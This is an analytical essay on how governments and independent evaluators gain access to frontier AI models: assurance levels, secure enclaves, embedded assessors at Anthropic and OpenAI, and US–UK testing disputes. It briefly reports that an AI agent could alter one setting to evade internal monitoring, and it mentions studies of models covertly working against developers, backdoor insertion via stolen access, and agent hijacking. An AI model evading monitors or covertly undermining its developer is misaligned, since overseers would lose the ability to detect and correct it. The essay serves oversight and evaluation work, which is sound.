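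AISI has published a good example of a claim that holds up under these questions. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI said the estimate applies when the model works in AISI's own test setup, uses up to 2.5 million tokens per task, and faces tasks similar to those in AISI's collection. It added that the token limit makes the results understate what models can do, but that it keeps the limit so results remain comparable over time. From this, a reader can tell that the figure is suitable for following a trend but not for deciding whether a company's network is safe.

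The same publication also shows how much a headline can depend on a few measurements. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with an estimate of 8 months made the previous November. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. But only six tasks measure the longest end of the scale, and the human completion times for most tasks are experts' guesses rather than timed attempts. AISI said the evidence does not show how fast progress will continue, when models will reach a particular ability, or how they would perform against defended systems.

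A reader also needs to know how much of a report depends on trusting the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an audit allows a reader to be. The access levels of Charnock and colleagues instead describe what an evaluator receives. At higher AALs, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the company, while audits at lower AALs mainly cover the properties of one system.

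AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the companies with the most advanced models to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-2 involves access to more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader review of its risks. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something that matters.

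A government report that used these levels would have to mark every fact it took on the developer's word. Agencies would find this uncomfortable because nobody can yet certify that a company hid nothing, but it would be useful for the same reason. Each conclusion should probably have its own level, rather than the whole report having one. A success on a verified checkpoint still stands whatever else the company concealed, while a finding that training never rewarded a certain behaviour may not hold if the company withheld one folder.

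Brundage and colleagues would also state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and withdraw the finding automatically if any of them no longer holds. They want reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and they want the company to have a chance to correct factual errors. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for openness about methods, findings and the nature of the access. It would also let evaluators explain where their conclusions differ from one another's or from those of company staff. The letter concerns independent evaluators inside companies, but a government's scientists could follow the same practice. Officials would often find a recorded disagreement more helpful than agreed wording that hides it.

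Governments have begun to set their own standards. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes reporting principles for all evaluators, including state agencies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, starts its practical advice with how to define an evaluation's objective. An agency that writes down the conclusion it hopes to test before it sees any results will find it harder to exaggerate afterwards what it tested.

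### Limits that remain with full access

No existing theory lets a scientist predict a frontier model's future conduct from its weights. Having the entire file isn't enough, somewhat as having a complete genome isn't enough for a biologist to predict an animal's behavior. An explanation can still be useful without a complete theory, but it has to predict something. Suppose a scientist thinks a certain internal state makes a model attack. She can write down, for 20 new scenarios, whether weakening that state will make attacks more or less common, and ask a colleague to run them. If each prediction were a coin toss, she would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts. Success would justify a narrow claim about that state in scenarios of that sort, but she still wouldn't know what else the model contains.

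Developers also change their models after an inspection, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. AISI's reasons to test again include new tools, further fine-tuning, a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and new software for running agents. One response is continuous access. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in a law article that governance should rest on continuing evaluation instead of isolated assessments. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the type of check to the pace of change: periodic deep study of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, a fresh review after a release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the deployed service.

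Continuous access can help an agency notice sooner that a finding is wrong, but it doesn't make small samples larger. An agency that ran The Last Ones ten times every month would usually miss a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, for the reason given earlier. It would do better to run many short, cheap tests and save the expensive simulations for when those tests show a change.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. A single agent with ten tools that a customer can switch on or off can be set up in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system and then to several agents adds many sources of variation. Chen and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI and Brookings, warn that results at one of these levels may not carry over to another. They cite a randomised trial by METR in which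 software developers expected AI tools to save them time but took longer to finish their work when they used them, a slowdown that no examination of the weights would have revealed.

The inspector can test the combinations of model and tools that customers use and name them in her conclusion. "This checkpoint, with web search and a code editor, did not attempt X in 500 runs" is a narrower claim than "this model is safe". A company that later adds email access can see that the claim no longer covers its product. Chen and colleagues also recommend studying agents in less controlled settings and collecting data on how people use them.

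The same few people are needed for all of this work. AISI could time human experts on just over a third of its narrow hacking tasks, and had only a few timed attempts at the six longest. Mythos Preview then solved all six every time, even under the token limit, so AISI needs specialists to write harder ones. Chen and colleagues report that evaluating some agents on one hacking benchmark costs tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits, not counting the engineers' time. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that CAISI and its private counterparts lack the time and access for rigorous testing. Granting more access without adding staff could make the shortage worse, because the same people would have more material to read.

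Language models can do much of the reading if someone checks their work. If a model grades 5,000 transcripts and experts reread 100 chosen at random without finding an error, the 3/n rule puts its error rate below about 3%. That is good enough for estimating a common behaviour, but not one that appears in one transcript in a thousand, because the grader could miss every instance and still pass the check. For rare behaviours, experts would have to read the transcripts most likely to contain them, or plant known examples and count how many the grader finds. An agency with six specialists can do this properly for two or three questions per model. It should choose those questions before it asks for access, because they determine which records it needs.

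## Where inspectors work and on what terms

Where an agency's scientists need to work also depends on the questions it chooses. They can measure a model's success rate on hacking tasks over the internet from their own offices, but to find out why a team left a faulty scoring rule in place, they have to talk to the team. The four main arrangements differ in who holds the model's weights and how much each side has to reveal.

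| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What the inspector can do | Likeliest leak | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special remote interface | Developer | Query unreleased versions; use log-probabilities, activations or fine-tuning if the interface offers them | Stolen passwords and keys; tests that the developer can read | The developer builds the interface; the inspector secures her own network |
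| Inspector's code on the developer's machines | Developer | Most white-box analyses that she can write in advance | Secrets hidden in the results | Staff time to review code; slow corrections |
| Work at the developer's offices | Developer | The same analyses, plus live systems, records and interviews | What visitors overhear and remember | Vetting, devices, desks and escorts; inspectors tied to one company |
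| Copy in a government facility | Developer and government | Every white-box method, including tests the developer never sees | Theft of the weights | Hardware, a secure building and engineers to get the model running |

### A remote interface

An API lets an inspector's programs send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, querying the final checkpoint and a version without guardrails, and reading the raw chain of thought. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

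Government testers have found serious faults without having the model's weights. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. It combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent and could then take over the agent's computer in about half of its attempts.

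Remote access is only as safe as the inspector's own network. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who steals an evaluator's access might copy weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. The risk is greatest when the interface exposes the model's internals. In a post on protecting confidential information, METR (2026) says it restricts most logins to approved devices, checks permission for each request to a model, and shows researchers only the transcripts they are authorised to see. Attackers still stole one of its access keys in 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR believes the thieves got nothing sensitive. The key gave access only to public models, whereas a key to an unreleased model with its filters off would have been much more useful to them.

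An honest inspector can also learn secrets from a generous interface. In most language models, the last step multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a fixed table of weights, W, to get the logits:

z = Wh

The list z has one entry for each possible token, often more than 100,000, but all of them depend on just d numbers, where d is the model's width. If an inspector collects more than d such lists and calculates how many are independent, the result is usually d. A developer can prevent this by returning only the few highest probabilities, but then she may not see the probability of the answer she is interested in.

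The developer can read whatever the inspector sends. This hardly matters for ordinary coding tasks, but an agency that tests for weapons knowledge may have questions it can't lawfully show to a company.

### The inspector's code on the developer's machines

An inspector whose code runs on the developer's machines has de facto white-box access. She can test the code on an open model before handing it over. Suppose she wants to train a probe on one layer's activations for 2,000 prompts, and each prompt gives 10,000 numbers of two bytes each. The raw activations come to 40 megabytes, and a rival could learn something from them. If her code trains and tests the probe on the developer's machines, it needs to send back only one number, the AUROC.

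Limiting the size of the results protects the weights very well. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, so smuggling it out at a limit of one megabyte a day would take a million days. The limit does little to protect smaller secrets, because a single sentence can describe a valuable training method. The developer's staff therefore have to read the inspector's code and results, and a bug that she could fix in a minute on her own computer may take her a day.

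Under this arrangement the developer still sees the inspector's questions. A secure enclave can hide them. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't ordinarily read what is inside. An agency with 300 classified questions and a developer that won't release its weights could use one as follows:

1. Both sides agree on a program that puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and reports only the score. Each side computes the program's fingerprint.
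2. The host loads the program into the enclave, which creates two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the enclave.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the public key and the fingerprint of the program it has loaded. It signs with a key that the chip maker installed at the factory. Engineers call this step attestation.
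4. Each side checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with its own. If they differ, someone has changed the program and both sides stop.
5. The developer encrypts its weights for the enclave, and the agency encrypts its questions.
6. The enclave decrypts both, runs the program, releases a result such as "41 of 300" and erases everything else.

A program can run the agency's questions on the model without showing the questions to the developer or the weights to the agency. It can also report a fingerprint of the weights, which the agency can compare with that of the version on sale. CAISI started work on such methods in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on data its users can't see.

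Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list privacy of inputs and privacy of outputs as separate technical problems. An enclave mainly protects inputs, so the score can still reveal something about the secret test. A dishonest developer could submit a dummy model that gives the right answer only when a question contains a certain word, such as a pathogen's name, and a wrong one otherwise. With enough guesses at the answers, the developer could infer from any score above zero that the word appears in the test. The agency can prevent most of this by limiting the number of runs and withholding the score until the end.

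The hardware has limits too. The developer and the agency both have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by timing their operations or tapping the machine's memory. Whoever hosts the machine is in the best position to try this. The agency's questions are at greater risk if the developer hosts it, and the model's weights are at greater risk if the agency does. A neutral data centre protects both better, but both sides then have to trust its operator. A frontier model also runs on many processors at once, and these have to encrypt the data they send one another.

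Cryptography can remove the need for a trusted chip, but it makes the computation much slower. In secret sharing, one side splits a number x into a random number r and the remainder x − r, and gives the parts to two separate computers. Neither part alone reveals x, but each computer can add up its parts of several numbers, and combining the two totals gives the sum. Multiplying takes extra messages between the computers, and a large language model does billions of multiplications for each token, so the method is far too slow for a frontier model today.

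The main drawback of an enclave for scientific work is probably that both sides have to approve the program beforehand. That works for a fixed test with a secret answer key but poorly for exploration, because scientists reading transcripts often find things they didn't know to look for, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

### The developer's offices and the government's

Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format" in March 2025. A year later, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how the company monitors its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that an agent could change a single setting to make the system misclassify its traffic, which monitoring would then probably miss. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems,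 and a tester with only a remote connection to the model would have had little chance of finding it.

On-site work can protect files better than remote access. Charnock and colleagues point to American patent cases, in which the opposing side's experts read source code on the owner's secured computers, take no copies away and leave a log of every visit. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week exercise on monitoring, separate from the Hugging Face investigation. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had both researchers accompanied and gave them devices that never left the premises.

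These measures can't control what visitors remember. An inspector may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, or an engineer may tell her over lunch about a concern he hasn't raised with his manager. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from teams outside the scope of their work and making them wait before they join a competitor. But the conversation over lunch may be what the inspector came for, so a developer that isolates her too strictly improves security but weakens the inspection.

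A copy of the weights in a government facility gives scientists the most freedom. They can repeat experiments at will, fine-tune the model on classified material, and work without the developer watching. American agreements already allow for testing in classified settings, but giving the government a copy of the weights is a much bigger step. A terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive, and a developer can't revoke a stolen copy the way it can revoke a stolen access key. The developer would also have to trust the agency not to use the model for its own operations, which would be hard if the facility belongs to an intelligence service.

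The hardware is expensive. Six of the specialised processors that run such models, with 192 gigabytes of memory each, would have just enough memory to hold the trillion-weight file. Fine-tuning every weight by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes in total, so it would need at least 84 processors, plus more for working memory. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need far less memory. The agency would also need the developer's own software to run the model efficiently, and its copy would go out of date with each new checkpoint. A government would probably need this arrangement only for tests too secret to run anywhere else and too open-ended for an enclave.

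### Seven questions to settle beforehand

Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that a developer and its evaluators should make before an embedded assessment begins. Their paper focuses on the risks of AI that developers use internally, but every choice except what to examine applies to embedded assessments in general.

| Question | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
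| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; those agents' security controls and permissions; whether models behave as intended | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they meet agreed criteria; continuously | Continuously |
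| When do they come? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights; security; independence; legal protection | All agreed in advance; the developer gives a reason for any refusal |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a notice that the assessment took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, under the evaluators' editorial control |
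| Who hears about serious problems? | No set person; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | The senior employee, then the board; later also government, for grave problems that nobody has resolved |

Continuous presence is the most demanding of these recommendations. With a fixed period, both sides can plan their staffing, but the work stops on the last day even if the evaluators have just found something odd. Evaluators who stay for years learn the systems and can check that a repair still works after the next update, but they may grow too friendly with the staff they assess. To counter this, Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues from outside the company periodically review the findings.

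Surprise visits are common in food and drug inspection because a factory can tidy up if it knows the date. They are less useful to a scientist studying an old training run, if the developer deposited fingerprints of the run's log at the time. Surprise helps her more when she wants to see how a team responds to a live alarm. But she would need a device and a login, which the developer can't easily arrange without learning that she is coming.

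Courts can also order companies to hand over written findings. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a company that lets evaluators in may therefore take on more legal risk than a rival that keeps them out. That is a serious reason to make access compulsory for all companies, or at least to agree early on how to handle a court's demand.

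### What Anthropic and OpenAI have granted

Private evaluators' contracts are the best evidence so far of what developers will accept when they are free to refuse. Anthropic announced the most generous terms on 15 October 2026, after both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public.

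The top tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Anthropic's announcement, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

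Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

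Keeping the architecture secret may not matter much for METR's work on risk, but it would hinder a government scientist more. She has to know how a model's layers fit together to decide where to place a probe, and a change of architecture might be the real reason two versions behave differently. She could ask for a general description of the layers, without the details that make training cheaper.

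OpenAI announced its first group of embedded assessors on 16 November 2026. The table draws on the announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators, which are quoted at length in the newsletter thezvi.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and records of changes | Two public reports |
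| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including any its own tests missed | Samples of that run's checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, test results and safety documents | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
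| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own tools | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may redact confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against gossip and faulty memories, but it also makes the hardest things to document, such as why a team ignored a warning, depend on the company's willingness to confirm them. If OpenAI declines,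 Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", and critics compared the programme with that promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that nobody can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but METR's own standard supports the magazine's criticism. METR had said in October that evaluators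 should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mikita Balesni, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, recalled in a post quoted by thezvi that auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in his last week there.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

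The critics are right about the promise, since an employee doesn't need a list of approved colleagues. The lack of an industry standard is a weak defence because Altman had set the standard himself. Still, the access has scientific value, since a scientist trying to trace a behaviour to its cause would first ask for checkpoints and rollouts from the largest reinforcement-learning run. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is a larger gap for governments.

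### When the inspector is a public official

A government scientist could sign the same contract as METR, but she would also be subject to laws that no contract can change.

If an inspector's tests use classified information, she needs a security clearance. Clearances can take months to get, and the United States generally grants them only to citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. The developer's engineers may not have clearances, so if she finds that a model gives dangerous help with a weapon, she may be unable to tell the people who could fix it which question it answered. Agencies can reduce this problem by writing an unclassified version of the test that triggers the same fault.

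An inspector's notes may become government records, which the public can ask to see. American freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a separate statute makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. British freedom-of-information law also exempts trade secrets, unless the public interest in releasing them outweighs the public interest in withholding them. An agency therefore can't promise a developer complete secrecy. It can leave raw material on the developer's machines and take only what it needs to support its conclusions, but it then has less evidence if someone challenges them.

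Whether inspectors must report offences they learn of depends on the country. French law requires public officials who learn of a crime in the course of their duties to inform the prosecutor, while English law imposes no such general duty. An engineer who explains how an agent got into another company's computers might be describing an offence, so the developer's lawyers will want to sit in on the interview. Before interviewing employees, the agency should tell them what it would have to report.

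Rules on inspectors' later employment have to address both biased findings and leaked methods. American law bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they have supervised, so that the hope of a job doesn't soften their findings. An AI developer is likely to worry more that an inspector will take its methods to a rival, which a rule modelled on the banking one wouldn't prevent. A bar that also covered rivals would protect the developer better, and a year is long enough for many training methods to lose much of their value. But only a few companies train frontier models, and a young scientist may turn down a government post that would temporarily bar her from working for any of them, unless the agency pays her during that period.

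### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Government inspectors in other industries have had the same kind of access as employees for decades. According to Charnock and colleagues, the American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and the federal banking regulator keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Federal rules give resident nuclear inspectors immediate access to the plant, equivalent to that of regular employees, and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners.

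The reasons for placing inspectors on site at power plants and banks also apply to AI developers. All three know more about their operations than any regulator can learn from documents, and conditions inside them change from day to day. An inspector who attends ordinary meetings learns what is normal, so she is more likely to notice when something isn't. All three also need rules to keep inspectors from growing too close to their hosts. Nuclear regulators, for example, rotate resident inspectors between plants.

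METR has less authority at Anthropic than government inspectors have at nuclear plants and banks. A nuclear plant needs a licence and a bank needs a charter, so neither can make its inspectors leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there. But METR has more freedom to publish. It can release its findings without permission, while American law keeps bank examiners' reports confidential, partly because a bad report could start a run on the bank. A government that copied bank supervision would have more power than METR has, but the public and other scientists might learn much less.

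Nuclear inspectors also work from a written standard. Engineers understand reactors well enough to set limits on temperature and pressure, and an inspector can check whether the plant stays within them. Nobody can yet write such limits for the training of a frontier model. A resident AI scientist would have to do research to find out what to check, which takes more people and time. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that large banks get whole teams backed by decades of established procedure. He is right if an audit means vouching for the whole company.

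OpenAI's terms are closer to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. As Charnock and colleagues explain, a country has to consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. The country may send its own people to accompany the inspectors, who keep to agreed "strategic points" within a site. These limits can work because the inspectors are accounting for a known material, and a well-placed measurement can show if some is missing. Nobody knows where the equivalent points in the training of an AI model would be, so a scientist who can look only where the developer chooses could easily miss something important.

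## The access governments have today

Most government scientists who test frontier models need the developer's consent, as METR does at Anthropic. In Britain and the United States, neither AISI nor its American counterpart can compel a developer to give access. The European Commission and the Chinese authorities can demand access by law, and a developer that refuses risks being fined or shut out of the market.

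Legal power doesn't necessarily bring deeper access. A statute lists what officials can demand and for which purposes, and a company's lawyers can limit officials to that list. A willing company can provide things that legislators didn't think of, such as a helpful-only version of its model and an engineer who knows how to run it. But it can also withdraw them, possibly just when a scientist has found something worth following up.

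Comparing the four systems requires knowing who inspects, what inspectors may see and when, whether the developer can refuse, and what the public learns. Some of this information is missing for Britain and the United States because the testing agreements are not public.

### The United Kingdom

AISI's own scientists inspect the models. Britain's only leading AI developer is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company, so AISI needs foreign companies' cooperation for nearly everything it tests. *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report from Reporter.gr, puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year. The American centre gets $10 million, about one-eighth as much, according to the Associated Press.

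Outsiders know what access AISI has mainly from what it publishes. Its publications show, for example, that it tested GPT-6 Astra before release with the filters off and the full reasoning visible. Outsiders can't tell whether the agreements entitle AISI to this access or whether each developer decides afresh for each model. They also don't know whether AISI has a guaranteed minimum number of days, whether it can ask for training records, or whether a developer can require changes to a report before publication.

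AISI's first published results, from May 2024, covered five models that were already public, identified only by colours. Simple jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) worked on all five, and none could complete long, complex tasks without supervision, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. AISI now often names the models and describes its methods in detail, but it still publishes only some of its results. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October 2026 that AISI was testing the latest models, he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Without a full list of the models tested, a reader can't tell whether the published results are typical.

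### Washington's request to test first

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only, and AISI was not among them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its tests before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. His letter did not give a reason for the restriction.

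A possible reason emerged later that month. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

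The claim of a standing policy seems to conflict with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra. Both could be true if American testers had finished with Astra first, since the White House asked the companies only to delay access. But a delay can have nearly the same effect as a refusal. If the American review takes 30 days and AISI then needs the 20 working days suggested in the EU's Code of Practice, the developer would have to hold back a finished model for about two months. If the developer will wait only one month, AISI gets the model on the day of release.

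On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would have access to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the American policy. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, attributes the change to Narayan's lobbying. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had helped ministers and technology executives talk. Asked how long the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He did not say whether AISI would now receive Mythos 5.1.

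The dispute shows that AISI may need consent from both a developer and the developer's home government. Even if a developer is willing to share a model, its government may ask it to wait, and the developer has good reason to comply. Earlier in 2026, the American government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. AISI had no enforceable legal right to Mythos 5.1, so it depended on political persuasion. Persuasion took until six weeks after the model's release, too late for a pre-release test.

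A British law giving inspectors access to every model sold in Britain would not have helped in this case, because Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. The lack of access also limits scientific understanding, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 but can't measure what changed in its successor.

### The American agreements

The American centre, CAISI, signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for a total of five developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Neither version is public, so outsiders can't tell what the scientists gained or lost.

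NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements in general terms. They cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research, and they allow tests in classified settings. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

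By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. This number is hard to interpret because one evaluation could be a week of queries and another several months of work. At $10 million a year, the centre would have had about $17.5 million for the 21 months after its first agreements, or at most $440,000 per evaluation on average, even if it spent everything on evaluations. That is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an audit with mainly black-box access. Staff from other agencies and free computing from developers may supplement the budget, but the centre probably can't afford many long studies of what causes a model's behaviour.

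The centre, now called CAISSI, has since become less stable. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director as well. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had stopped.

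Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and their account is not evidence that anyone has altered a finding. Some critics fear officials could now soften or suppress results to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

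### The NSA and Executive Order 14409

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a separate way for the government to access unreleased models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design the programme. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, has only a consulting role. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says that putting an intelligence agency in the lead role for evaluating commercial AI is a significant choice.

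The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. A model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the programme, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreement with the developer.

A participating developer can first ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The order doesn't specify how long this step can take or what access the government gets for it. If the model is covered, the developer can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners, so it could influence whether AISI or another foreign institute gets access next.

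The government's window can open up to 30 days before selected partners get a model, and developers often give powerful models to these partners well before the public release. News reports, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, tend to shorten the rule to 30 days before release. If a company plans to give a model to security firms on 1 June and to everyone else on 1 August, the government's window could open on 2 May, three months before the public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply with the order. An earlier draft set the window at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

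The order does not define "access" either. It requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insiders who might leak, but it does not mention weights or versions with fewer safeguards. By 1 August, the agencies had finished a framework for carrying out the order. It could contain these details, but the public has not seen it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen its details ahead of a briefing that day. CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it as of 10 September.

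The secrecy covers more than the test questions. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary drawing on a report by Axios, lists what the public won't learn: the criteria for judging models, the companies taking part, the trusted partners and the reasoning behind any result. Publishing classified hacking tests would spoil them and might help attackers. Publishing a list of participating companies would carry much less risk and would let outsiders see which developers had refused.

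A developer can legally refuse, but Ropes & Gray warns that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the review periods and the class of trusted partners. The restrictions on Anthropic's foreign releases make this more likely, because a company that may need the government's permission to sell abroad will not want to seem uncooperative.

### What the new task force has changed

On 4 October 2026 Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new group called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group has 120 days to assess AI's risks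 and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. If the 120 days began with the announcement, its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

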